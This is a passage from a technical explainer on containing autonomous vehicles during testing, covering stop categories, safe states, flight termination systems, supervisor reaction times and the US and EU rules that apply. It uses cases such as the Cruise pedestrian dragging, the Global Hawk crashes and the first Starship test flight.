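The team could reduce the risk of running the real boat by moving some of the testing into simulation. If it planned 1,000 hours on the water and simulated 900 of them instead, the expected harm from the whole programme would fall tenfold, assuming the rate of harm per hour on the water stayed the same. Correcting the shared receiver would reduce the expected harm twentyfold, and doing both would reduce it by a factor of 200.

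But the remaining 100 hours are likely to cover the conditions that the simulator reproduces worst, so dangerous behaviour may be more frequent during those hours. The Department of Defense considers simulation most effective as a complement to live testing and advises against using it as a replacement. One limitation it mentions is that some decision software runs properly only at normal speed, so a faster simulation may be less realistic.

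Testers can also combine the two methods in one run. The real boat crosses empty water while its software receives data about a simulated ferry, so a wrong turn doesn't cause a collision. The department recommends this mixed testing for high-risk encounters but still requires a way to keep the real boat in the empty water.

### What if the system has to work without a link?

Some autonomous systems have to operate without contact with a person. Radio barely penetrates seawater, for example, so the operator of an undersea vehicle may have no way to send a stop command. A rule that a person must always be able to stop the system would make such a vehicle impossible to test.

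The argument requires containment, and a person with a stop button is only one way to provide it. In precept DSP-7, the Department of Defense recommends that an uncrewed system move to a safe state after unexpectedly losing communication for a set time. A vehicle that is expected to be out of contact can use its own clock or depth sensor to trigger the same response. A small battery limits how far the vehicle can travel even if all its software fails.

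A test can also include a link that the finished product will not have. The team might start with a communications cable between the vehicle and a boat, and remove it only after many good runs. The cable may affect how the vehicle moves, so the last tests have to take place without it. By then the team should know more about how often the vehicle misbehaves and can choose the battery and the size of the closed area accordingly.

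### Does a stop control make people careless?

People who trust a stop button may take risks they would otherwise avoid. In the harbour example, containment reduces the expected harm from 0.001 to 0.00001 per hour. If this reassures the team so much that it reopens the pier, and people are then on it all the time, the expected harm becomes 0.1 × 0.01 × 1, or 0.001 again. The added exposure cancels the whole benefit of containment. If the button is also less reliable than the team believes, the test is more dangerous than it would have been with no button and a nearly empty pier.

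Containment can make people less careful even when the equipment works as intended, since one of its purposes is to let a team try more demanding tests. The team can counter this by deciding before the first run how many people may be near the boat, and keeping to that limit even when the containment works well. Staged emergencies also help, because the team then has a record of how often the button has failed rather than just an impression. People would be more careful without the button, but that wouldn't protect them if the boat turned towards the pier.

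### Does intervention hide what the test should reveal?

When a supervisor takes over, the team can't see what the system would have done next. If this happens often, the team could complete a long test programme and still know very little about the boat's worst behaviour.

Interventions still provide some information. If the supervisor takes over ten times in 100 hours, the team can estimate a rate of 0.1 dangerous behaviours per hour. The true rate may be lower, since the boat might have corrected itself some of those times, or higher if the supervisor missed some. The Department of Defense expects a monitoring system to record data for later diagnosis. The team can use this log to reconstruct what the sensors measured and which commands the controller was issuing when it lost control of the boat, and can run the controller from that point in simulation, though simulation has its limitations.

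A barrier or a large empty basin lets a run continue where a takeover would end it, so a team that wants to study dangerous behaviour should rely on these as much as it can and use the stop control late. This objection supports giving the system more room, which is safe only if something reliable stops it at the edge.

### The main general rules

These arguments give a careful team reasons to want containment, but they do not create a legal duty. Most general rules about stopping autonomous systems apply to finished products.

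For the US military, the relevant texts include the ethical principle that AI should be "governable" and the 2021 safety precepts. They also include the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, and its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Among civilian texts, Article 14 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) covers human oversight, and Article 60 covers some real-world tests. ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), an international technical specification, covers the controllability of automated AI systems.

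| Rule | Who should be able to stop what | Force during a test |
|---|---|---|
| "Governable" principle | Deployed systems; names no person | Indirect |
| Directive 3000.09 | Covers autonomous weapons with and without an operator override | Binding within the department, for weapon systems |
| Precept OSP-9 | Operator takes control of an uncrewed system | Guidance |
| Precept OSP-10 | Operator aborts an uncrewed system's mission | Guidance |
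| Manual 5000.101 | Fielded systems, for example through automatic disengagement | Binding within the department, for operational and live-fire tests |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human overseer interrupts a high-risk system in use | Concerns use |
| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Provider suspends or ends a real-world test | Law, for the tests it covers |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | People or other authorised agents take control of an AI system | Voluntary |

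### European law and the international specification

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. This duty, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, does not yet apply. Because Article 14 concerns systems in use, it will require developers to build the stop function before selling the product, but not to have it working when testing starts.

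The EU AI Act generally exempts research, development and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 sets conditions for such tests of certain high-risk systems. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. After a serious incident, the provider must reduce the danger immediately or, if it can't, suspend or end the test.

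The requirement that decisions be reversible suits software that ranks job applicants, since an employer can discard the ranking. It is harder to apply to a moving machine, because nobody can reverse a collision. Cars and aircraft largely come under separate European product laws, and the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 treats control as something engineers can design and check. Someone has to be able to observe and change the system's state, and the document also covers how control passes from one party to another. The specification is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it.

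### The "governable" principle

The US Secretary of Defense established five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual defines an AI capability as governable if it fulfils its intended functions and can detect and avoid unintended consequences. The definition also requires the ability to disengage or deactivate "deployed systems" that show unintended behaviour. It does not specify whether a person or another machine should do this.

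Read literally, the principle does not cover a boat that heads for a pier on its third trial, because nobody has deployed it yet. A broader reading is more sensible. If people must be able to deactivate the boat when it enters service, designers have to provide the means beforehand and somebody has to test them. The department's 2021 guide also treats the principle as a goal for designers. But even on this reading, the stop function only has to work by the time of deployment, after the team has completed its early and perhaps most dangerous runs.

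Waiting that long is also poor engineering. In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense says that adding safety monitors after initial development makes safety harder to achieve. It also acknowledges that there are no clear, established standards for implementing or testing the five principles. So two teams could both claim that their boats are governable when one has a tested fuel valve and the other has an untested button on a screen.

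Similar wording appears in an international declaration on the military use of AI, which the US State Department issued in 2023. The declaration calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems. Fifty-eight countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. The department intends the directive to reduce the probability and consequences of failures, especially those that could lead to attacks on unintended targets.

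According to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which nobody programmed and which arises from the interaction of a system's parts. If developers change the system after its initial operational tests, testers must check that the change hasn't degraded critical safety features. This check is easier when those features are separate from the learned controller, because retraining the controller then doesn't change them. The guidebook recommends the same principles for autonomous systems that aren't weapons, but only as good practice.

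The department first issued the directive in 2012. As of March 2026, the latest update was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September 2026, so a team planning a weapons test should check for a later version before relying on the 2023 text.

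### "Appropriate and feasible"

The 2021 precepts are more specific about who should be able to stop the system. Under operational safety precept OSP-9, the operator should be able to take control "as appropriate and feasible". Under OSP-10, the operator should be able to abort the mission "if appropriate and feasible". The word "as" suggests that control can be partial. For example, an operator might be able to steer but not change the speed. The word "if" allows for systems in which the operator cannot abort at all.

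The qualifier makes sense for an undersea vehicle out of radio contact, but a developer could also misuse it by leaving out a second radio to save money and then calling an abort command infeasible. To guard against this, the Department of Defense asks programmes to document any departure from the precepts and give an engineering reason for it. The official with authority to accept the added risk should then review and approve the departure.

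The related design precept, DSP-8, has no such qualifier. It recommends an abort function that brings the system to a safe state. An undersea vehicle could satisfy it with an abort that starts on board, even if its operator cannot send the command. The department also recommends specific measures to test the change to a safe state, and an individual abort for any system that does not respond to a command sent to its whole group.

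The separate override that the guide recommends under OSP-10 could also let an intruder disable the system, so the department advises designers to protect it against unauthorised commands. An unauthenticated radio channel would be independent of the controller, but anyone with a transmitter could use it to end the test.

All the precepts are guidance. They are meant to support safe operation during testing as well as in service, but they do not set requirements for how testers work.

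### Manual 5000.101

The manual is binding within the department. Testers must consider range safety in their plans, record whether a model is trained during test events, and evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. They must also support the monitoring of fielded systems, which can include automatic disengagement and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual has no separate rule that someone must be able to stop the system during the test.

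Its scope is also narrower than its title suggests. It concentrates on supervised learning, and the Department of Defense excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. That leaves out many robot controllers trained in simulation, as well as software agents built on language models. It covers operational and live-fire tests, whereas the harbour trials are developmental tests.

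Suppose the harbour boat belongs to the US military, carries no weapons and learned to steer by reinforcement learning. Directive 3000.09 does not apply because the boat is not a weapon, and the manual does not apply because of how the boat was trained and the stage of testing. The "governable" principle refers to deployed systems, and OSP-9 and OSP-10 are only recommendations. None of these texts strictly requires the team to have a working stop control on the first crossing. The department's engineering rules would still require a system safety effort from the boat's programme, and the people responsible for the harbour could refuse permission. If they want a stop control on board before the boat leaves the dock, they have to make it a condition of the test.

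## Stops, safe states and termination

If the people responsible for the harbour insist on a stop control, the team still has to decide what it will do. It could cut the boat's power, brake first and then cut the power, or hold the boat still with the engine running. Factories faced the same choice long before autonomous boats existed.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine brakes, then cuts power once it has stopped. A category 2 stop keeps the motors powered both during braking and afterwards.

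Suppose a warehouse cart is moving at 2 metres per second. With the power off, friction slows it by 0.2 metres per second every second, and it rolls for 2² / (2 × 0.2) = 10 metres. If the motors brake it ten times as hard in a Category 1 stop, it stops within 1 metre. Category 1 is better when someone is standing 5 metres away, provided the motors and their electronics work. If the electronics have failed, the cart may not brake at all. Designers therefore often add a timer that cuts the power after a second or two, whether or not the cart has stopped.

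An emergency stop may use only category 0 or category 1, and designers choose between them by assessing the machine's risks. Category 2 is not allowed because it leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set the machine moving while someone is reaching into it. It suits routine pauses, such as when a robot arm waits for a worker to load a part. Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine; someone has to give a separate command.

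On a machine with a learned controller, designers can keep the stop independent by wiring the button to the motor electronics.

### A safe state depends on the situation

Emergency stops suit machines that are safe once they are stationary and unpowered, such as most machines bolted to a factory floor. For other systems, the safe state depends on the situation. In a Department of Defense example, armed weapons are considered unsafe in transport but safe when the system is engaging a target.

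Cutting power to a robot arm can be dangerous. Many arms have spring-applied brakes that lock the joints when the current stops, but if the arm is holding a 20-kilogram casting with an electromagnet, the casting falls. A gripper held closed by a spring would keep its grip. If the arm has pinned a worker against a bench, the locked joints keep the worker trapped, so colleagues need a way to release the brakes by hand.

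After a failure, a car should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", and the best one depends on what still works. Stopping in a live lane is the easiest manoeuvre, but other drivers may run into the car. On a motorway, a car that can still detect its surroundings and steer would do better to reach the hard shoulder. If its cameras have failed, changing lanes could be more dangerous than stopping.

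A drifting boat is safe only until it reaches an obstacle. If the engine is in neutral 60 metres from the pier and an onshore wind pushes the boat at half a metre per second, it reaches the pier in two minutes. An offshore wind would carry it away from the pier, perhaps into the ferry route. The team could instead let the boat hold its position under power, but this is unsafe when a swimmer is near the propeller.

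An **aircraft in flight** can stay in a safe state only for a limited time. A small drone can hover until its battery runs low. An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay up, so its safe state is a path, such as a circle over empty land, which it can follow only until its fuel runs out. The team therefore needs a second safe state for when the first ends. If the engine fails, the aircraft needs that second state immediately. The Department of Defense gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft that lost its engine and tried to glide to a waypoint its planners had chosen for recovery.

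### Ordering an abort and presetting a response

Two of the department's design precepts deal with reaching a safe state. The abort function in DSP-8 need not stop everything the system is doing. If an uncrewed aircraft flying a fixed pattern meets other traffic, an abort can stop the pattern and send the aircraft to another waypoint. The department therefore recommends that designers list the functions an abort can stop, which may include movement, learning and weapon firing. The system should alert whoever is controlling it when it aborts, and should be able to abort on its own if it detects an internal fault or tampering.

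DSP-11 covers failures that leave no time to send an order or no link to send it over. It recommends that the system move to a preset safe state after any failure that affects safety. The department intends this to make designers analyse failures in advance. One example is a ground vehicle that lost its command signal and drove itself at reduced speed to a preselected exit point, with sensors to avoid obstacles behind it. For an aircraft, the preset response can be a crash, provided it happens in a safe zone.

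Planners choose these responses without knowing what situation the system will be in when it needs them. They can write several and have the system select one based on its location and damage. The system then has to assess its situation correctly, possibly just after the failure of something it needs to do this.

### A fallback manoeuvre in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, wrongly tried to pull over after hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver in another car had hit her first and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped with her underneath. When it then tried to pull over, it dragged her about 6 metres, reaching roughly 12 kilometres per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

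Cruise explained the error in a recall filing with the US road safety regulator that November. The car's software had classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to move the car out of the lane after a side impact and to keep it in place after other impacts. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate found that a side camera still showed the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software was no longer tracking her. The car finally stopped when it detected that its wheels were turning at different speeds.

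Pulling over is a sensible fallback for a car blocking traffic and probably prevents some collisions, but the choice between moving and staying depended on the same perception system that had lost the pedestrian. The Department of Defense's operational precept OSP-2 recommends treating an uncrewed system as unsafe until someone can verify that it is in a safe state. Under this precept, a car that has just hit a person would stay still until someone had located that person, which a human driver would do by getting out to look.

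Never moving after a collision would also be risky on a motorway, where another vehicle could hit the stationary car. Waiting is much easier to justify on a city street, where traffic is slower. The team therefore needs different rules for different roads, and should require more evidence for a fallback that moves the car than for one that keeps it still.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless fleet had driven only about 5 million miles, so ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal the problem. A staged test with a dummy under the car could have revealed it in an afternoon. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep the car stationary after such a collision.

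### How a flight termination system works

A rocket that has lost control cannot stop and wait for help as a car can, and an aircraft may be unable to reach any of its preset safe states. In these cases the test range (the closed area and the organisation that runs it) can end the flight. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets out how American test ranges expect the equipment that ends a flight to work. This equipment is part of a larger flight safety system, which also tracks the vehicle and receives data about its condition.

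**Tracking** gives the vehicle's position and velocity, from radar on the ground or from satellite receivers and motion sensors on board.

The **decision rule** sets when the range must act. Before the flight, safety staff draw limits around towns and other protected areas. They have to place each limit well short of the area, because the vehicle keeps moving while people and equipment react. Suppose a vehicle is flying towards a town at 300 metres per second. If the display lags by 1 second, the officer takes 3 seconds to decide and the equipment takes a quarter of a second to respond, the vehicle travels 1,275 metres before anything happens. The staff must also add the distance that wreckage could travel as it falls. A slower system therefore needs tighter limits, which may force the range to end flights that would have recovered.

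The **command link** carries the order. On most ranges, the action must follow the command within 250 milliseconds. Across 95% of the directions around the vehicle, the signal must be at least 12 decibels above the minimum the receiver needs, or about 16 times the power. The receiver must accept an "arm" command before "terminate", so that a single stray command doesn't destroy the vehicle. Range safety staff operate the consoles, and the company or team that owns the vehicle may not activate the system without their approval. This keeps the decision away from people who badly want the flight to continue.

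The **termination device** must irreversibly prevent the vehicle from reaching any protected area. On a rocket, it might use explosives to open the propellant tanks. For an aircraft, the Council notes that it may be better to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft cannot glide or stay in controlled flight.

Some devices also act when they lose power. The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft on flight safety systems from the US aviation regulator, describes a valve that closes if its electrical or pneumatic control fails. If the harbour team fitted such a valve to the boat's fuel line, a flat battery or a loose wire would stop the engine, possibly in the path of a ferry. The FAA therefore asks designers who use such parts to analyse how often they might end a flight by mistake and what would happen if they did.

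### When the link fails

An order to terminate is useless if it can't reach the vehicle. In one of the Department of Defense's examples, an uncrewed aircraft that loses its command link keeps flying until it is out of range, because nobody has programmed a return point into its navigation software. *Questions Remain over Cause of Global Hawk Crash*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a similar case in service over Afghanistan in August 2011. A controller lost every link with a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed US Air Force aircraft, which flew on until ordinary turbulence upset it and then fell from 51,000 feet. Investigators could not determine a clear cause.

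Losing the link that steers an aircraft is less serious than losing the link that can end its flight. If only the steering link is lost, the autopilot can fly the aircraft home or circle while an officer watches, ready to end the flight. If the termination link is lost too, nobody on the ground can intervene. The Range Commanders Council therefore allows an automatic termination that acts only when both links are lost. An aircraft without an autopilot must fall inside the evacuated area if it loses its steering link.

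The automatic response needs a timer because radio links often drop out briefly. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 100 metres per second, 6 kilometres from the range boundary, and its wreckage could travel 2 kilometres after termination. The timer has to run out within 40 seconds. If the team sets it to 2 seconds, the aircraft is much less likely to leave the range, but losing the signal briefly behind a hill could trigger termination and destroy the aircraft.

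The Council also describes reducing false alarms by connecting two receivers so that neither terminates the flight while the other still has a working link. If each wrongly loses its link on one flight in 1,000, and the faults are independent, both will do so on one flight in a million. But a hill can block both receivers at once, and then the second adds almost no protection.

Designers also have to consider messages that arrive late. The Department of Defense suggests limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid. Otherwise an aircraft could regain its link and carry out a turn that made sense ten minutes earlier. The department also wants systems to distinguish planned losses of communication from unexpected ones, so that an aircraft doesn't abort its flight every time it enters a known radio shadow.

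Satellites can relay commands to distant aircraft, but the link can be unreliable and slow. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Safety System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operation* (2008) describes a prototype that used the Iridium satellite phone network to send commands from Edwards Air Force Base in California to an uncrewed aircraft flying over Maryland. In about 104 hours of link tests, the airborne unit was available only 96.6% of the time, against a requirement of 99.9%. Commands could also take up to 4 seconds to arrive, during which an aircraft flying at 200 metres per second would travel 800 metres.

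The ground station was also slow to detect a lost connection, registering it some time after the airborne unit had stopped accepting data. The airborne unit was disconnected for 3.5 hours in total, but the ground station recorded only 1.2 hours. For the remaining 2.3 hours, an officer could have believed the link was working when the aircraft would not have received a command. Regular test messages reduced the problem in a 24-hour trial.

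The satellite system also let an officer order an aircraft to return to base or fly a pattern around fixed coordinates while engineers looked for a solution, instead of destroying it. The Council thought this might remove the need for conventional termination equipment on aircraft that had already shown high reliability in flight tests. An aircraft in early tests of a learned controller would not yet have shown that reliability.

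### From human to onboard decisions

Another way to avoid depending on the link is to put the decision rule on the vehicle. In an autonomous flight termination system, an onboard computer compares the vehicle's position and motion with limits that people set before the flight. If the vehicle crosses a limit, flies erratically or starts to break up, the computer ends the flight without waiting for an officer to react or send a radio command.

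American space launches have largely moved in this direction. A policy published by Space Launch Delta 30, the Space Force unit at Vandenberg in California, required launch operators on the Eastern and Western Ranges to switch to autonomous flight safety systems by 1 October 2025. The underlying memo, quoted in Defense Daily, allows existing test programmes to keep using the ranges' command-destruct service until 1 October 2030. After that, a programme that needs a person on the ground to send the destruct command must provide its own equipment.

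The policy covers space launches, so it doesn't require autonomous termination for a drone over a desert. Under the Range Commanders Council's 2025 standard, the onboard system may supplement the command link, but it may replace the link only with specific approval for the mission, vehicle and range.

People still make the decision, but they make it before launch, when they load the limits. The computer applies whatever limits it holds to whatever position it receives, whereas an officer watching a rocket can notice that a display looks wrong and ask a colleague. The Council therefore requires at least two independent tracking sources, with no gap in the data longer than 3 seconds. Engineers must be able to check remotely that the right limits are on board and to test the finished system on the ground with a simulated flight. Independent reviewers must check the software. None of this requires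 the termination software to learn, so a rocket could have a learned controller and a termination computer with fixed rules.

### An aircraft destroyed by mistake

A termination system can fail by ending a flight that should have continued. On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk was flying normally through the China Lake range in California when its termination system activated without an order from the aircraft's team. The system then worked as designed. According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, the Global Hawk rolled onto its back in front of the crewed F-16 following it, shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its control surfaces for a spiral.

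The signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where another team was testing a termination command. Aviation Week's *Faulty signal caused Global Hawk crash* gives the aircraft's altitude as 41,000 feet and its cost as $45 million. The manufacturer's programme manager told Norris, an aviation journalist, that it was flying high enough to receive a signal from more than 250 kilometres away. Geometry supports this, since the line of sight from 41,000 feet to the ground is about 400 kilometres, ignoring mountains. From 1,000 metres it is only 113 kilometres, so a low-flying aircraft in the same place would probably have been out of range.

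NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that the Global Hawk received both the arm and terminate commands, so requiring the first before the second didn't help. A two-step sequence protects against random noise, but not against a genuine transmitter sending both commands. *Time* reports that the other team was preparing for a different Global Hawk test, which may explain why this aircraft recognised the commands.

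The ranges' procedure for preventing interference applied only within a single training area, and Nellis and Edwards were in different ones. FlightGlobal reports that the Air Force changed its flight procedures after the investigation. Better coordination helps if it covers every transmitter within 400 kilometres. A technical remedy is to give each vehicle its own code, so that it ignores commands meant for another. The satellite prototype that the Range Commanders Council described in 2008 authenticated and encrypted its commands. The drawback of individual codes is that an officer who has the wrong one can't terminate the vehicle.

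The Air Force announced the next day that the crash had hurt nobody and damaged no property on the ground (Baker, 1999, *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards*). The team lost an expensive aircraft, but it had chosen a place where an aircraft could fall safely. Over a town, the same mistaken termination could have killed people, so a team should avoid relying on termination where it has no safe place for the wreckage.

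### A rocket that kept flying

The opposite error is acting too late or too weakly. SpaceX launched Starship on its first full test flight from the Texas coast on 20 April 2023. Several engines failed, and the rocket could no longer steer and began to tumble. The onboard termination system detected that the rocket had left its planned path and fired its explosives.

SpaceX stated that all of Starship's detonators fired as expected, but that the rocket broke up only after an unexpected delay, 237 seconds after engine ignition. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 500 metres per second covers 20 kilometres in that time, so the range has to allow for such a delay when it decides how large an area to clear.

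The computer had the right limits, detected that the rocket had crossed them and triggered the charges. But the engineers had overestimated the effect of the charges on that rocket, the largest ever flown. Testing the computer and detonators separately could not reveal this error. Finding it required an accurate analysis of how the tanks would break, or an experiment on a structure like the real one.

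The flight caused no reported injuries. When the FAA closed its investigation in September 2023, it listed 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the autonomous flight safety system. SpaceX modified the system and tested it again. On the next flight, in November 2023, the upper stage's termination system fired and the stage broke up.

### The 0.999 requirement

The Range Commanders Council requires a termination system to have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence, meaning the evidence must show with that confidence that it fails in no more than one in 1,000 attempts. US launch law has the same figure in a rule for the ground equipment that sends the command, which CustomsMobile, a republisher of federal regulations, still showed in February 2026. If the ground equipment and the vehicle's equipment each just meet 0.999 and fail independently,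 the probability that both work is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.998.

The FAA's draft circular bases the requirement for a flight safety system on the number of public casualties expected if the vehicle fails and nothing stops it. Above 0.01 expected casualties for a foreseeable failure, the operator needs a highly reliable system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a reliability of 0.900 at 95% confidence can be enough. Below 0.001, the rule does not require a flight safety system. An operator who moves a test away from people can therefore use simpler equipment.

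By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating a reliability of 0.999 by trials alone would take about 3,000 consecutive successes (2,995 to be exact). Even 0.900 would take 29. At one trial a day, the 0.999 programme would last more than eight years, and each full trial could destroy a vehicle.

Real programmes test far fewer complete units. The FAA says that one to three of each component typically go through qualification, the harsh testing that shows whether a design works. Three successes out of three alone demonstrate a reliability of only 0.37 at 95% confidence (0.37³ is about 0.05), so the rest of the evidence has to come from other sources.

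Much of the evidence for a termination system's reliability comes from design analysis. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required operators to use a statistically valid model that combined the reliability of each component and included the effects of storage, transport and flight. Redundancy accounts for much of the reliability in such a model. Suppose a vehicle has two identical sets of termination equipment, either of which can end the flight. If each works with probability 0.97, and they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009, so the pair works with probability 0.9991. Demonstrating 0.97 takes only 99 successful trials of one set.

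The saving depends on the two sets failing independently. If one in ten of each set's failures comes from a cause that disables both, the pair fails with probability 0.003 from shared causes and about 0.0007 from separate ones, so its reliability is only about 0.996. To avoid shared causes, the Council requires separate batteries, cables and connectors, and asks designers to place duplicate components as far apart as possible, such as on opposite sides of a rocket.

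Component tests then check the assumptions behind the model. Engineers run acceptance tests on every unit that will fly to find manufacturing defects. They test separate qualification units under harsher conditions, and those units don't have to be fit for flight afterward. For passive electrical parts, the Council sets a minimum acceptance range of −24 °C to 61 °C and widens it by 10 degrees at each end for qualification. Acceptance takes 8 temperature cycles and qualification at least 24. A part that works at 71 °C will probably work at 61 °C, so the harsher test provides more information than another success under normal conditions.

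The FAA's draft calls for an end-to-end test of the assembled system no more than 14 days before the planned launch, and a repeat if anyone disconnects a cable afterwards. Under the draft, analysts would also count a system's reliability as zero if it cannot survive the conditions in which it may have to act.

The Council considers its 0.999 requirement met when a system complies with the standard's rules for design, component testing and preflight checks. The figure is therefore an engineering prediction supported by long experience with similar equipment, and nobody has measured it on the finished system. Relying on such a prediction is reasonable for receivers and batteries, which resemble those on earlier vehicles. The Starship flight showed that it is less reliable for a new kind of vehicle, because the prediction may leave out something that has to happen after every component has worked.

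The harbour team can test its stop more easily, because closing a fuel valve doesn't destroy it. On a bench, at one closure a minute, the team could complete 2,995 trials in 50 hours. But a bench test doesn't expose the valve to salt water, and the engine may run for several seconds on the fuel left in the line. The team should therefore also close the valve on the boat at full speed in open water, and measure how far the boat travels before it stops.

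## People as the means of containment

Unless a monitor closes the harbour boat's fuel valve, a person has to decide to close it. Many tests rely mainly on people for containment, such as a safety driver with a foot over the brake or the safety pilots of the X-62A, an experimental fighter jet. A valve that has closed 2,995 times on a bench will probably close the next time too, but a person who has reacted well that many times may still be distracted, for example by a phone.

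### From noticing to stopping

An intervention takes five steps. The safety supervisor notices that something is wrong, understands what is happening, decides to intervene, acts, and then waits for the vehicle to respond.

Suppose a test car is travelling at 18 metres per second (about 40 miles per hour) towards a stalled van. The supervisor takes 1 second to notice that the car isn't slowing, 0.7 seconds to understand that the software has missed the van, 0.5 seconds to decide to brake and 0.3 seconds to press the pedal. In those 2.5 seconds the car covers 45 metres. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 18² / (2 × 7) = 23 metres. To stop in time, the supervisor must be able to recognise the van from 68 metres away. If the van only becomes recognisable at 50 metres, the car has 5 metres left for braking and hits it at nearly 16 metres per second.

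A person driving an ordinary car would brake for the van. A supervisor first has to judge whether the car will brake by itself, and how easy that is depends on how the car normally brakes. If it usually brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it should start slowing 81 metres before the van. A supervisor who sees no braking at that point has 58 metres, or 3.2 seconds, before hard braking becomes necessary. If the car usually brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it starts at about 40 metres, which leaves the supervisor just under a second.

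A supervisor who waits to see whether the second car will brake will be too late to intervene. Intervening sooner means interrupting many approaches that the car would have handled, which spoils those runs as evidence. The team can avoid both problems by setting the car to brake early during tests, even if the finished product will brake later.

The danger often grows after a person has started to act. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected data on 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers using driver-assistance systems. They measured time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than at any point in the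 previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

These drivers also braked less hard than the 7 metres per second squared assumed in the example. When the gap was closing rapidly, their median peak deceleration was 3.3 metres per second squared, though many may not have needed to brake harder. But a supervisor who braked no harder than 3.3 in front of the van would need 49 metres to stop instead of 23, so a team that counts on 7 should check that its supervisors reach it.

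### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, uses the word "supervisability" for how well a person can catch a system's failures. Supervisability depends on the kind of failures and how often they occur. A supervisor stays alert when a car makes a mistake every few minutes, but has little reason to expect one today if the car has driven well for weeks.

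An invented comparison shows how this can make testing more dangerous as the software improves.

| Miles between failures | Share the supervisor misses | Miles between unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 200,000 |

From the first row to the second, the software's failure rate falls to a hundredth of what it was, but the supervisor misses 500 times as large a share of the failures, so unhandled failures are five times as frequent. The supervisor could miss no more than one failure in 100 if the second car were to be as safe as the first. In the third row, failures are so rare that the car is safer than in the first row even with a supervisor who misses half of them.

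Koopman likewise places the greatest danger at intermediate failure rates, where failures are still frequent enough to hurt people but too rare to hold anyone's attention. His curves are hypothetical too, so they can't establish how many miles between failures are the most dangerous. They do suggest that a team should tighten supervision once the software starts to work well, even though the natural temptation is to relax it.

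### Experiments on attention and takeover

*When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of distracted drivers, cites evidence that long periods of passive monitoring make people less vigilant and slower to take over, and raise the risk of a crash when automation fails. Silent failures, in which the software misses a hazard and so gives no warning, are the hardest to catch.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 drivers on silent failures in a driving simulator that moves with the simulated car. All had held a licence for at least two years and knew driver-assistance systems. Each driver met six failures on a city route, with hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a construction zone straight ahead. The hazard, or a clue to it, came into view 8 to 15 seconds in advance. Drivers never took over in 32 of the 218 events analysed, or about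 one in seven. Drivers missed more failures at night and when something hid the hazard at first. Darkness also made them act about 0.6 seconds later on average.

One in seven is a lot for people who had practised a silent failure just before the drive and then faced six more in a single session. The hazards were deliberately difficult and the participants were not professional safety drivers, so a trained crew should do better. Still, the result makes the first row of the table look optimistic, because that row assumes frequent failures keep a supervisor almost perfectly alert.

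The researchers also compared displays projected onto the driver's view. Boxes around objects the software had detected improved drivers' awareness of their surroundings, as measured by a questionnaire. A line showing the car's planned path raised their trust in the car but did not significantly improve their awareness. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, though drivers with greater awareness took over more often. A test team should therefore be wary of using the planned-path display on its own, because more trust without more awareness could make a supervisor less careful.

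Simulators leave out much of what makes a supervisor's job hard. In this experiment, the simulation paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake past a tenth of its travel, then skipped ahead as if the car had avoided the hazard. A "successful" takeover therefore meant only that the driver had acted, perhaps too late or too weakly to prevent a real collision. The participants also knew that nobody could get hurt.

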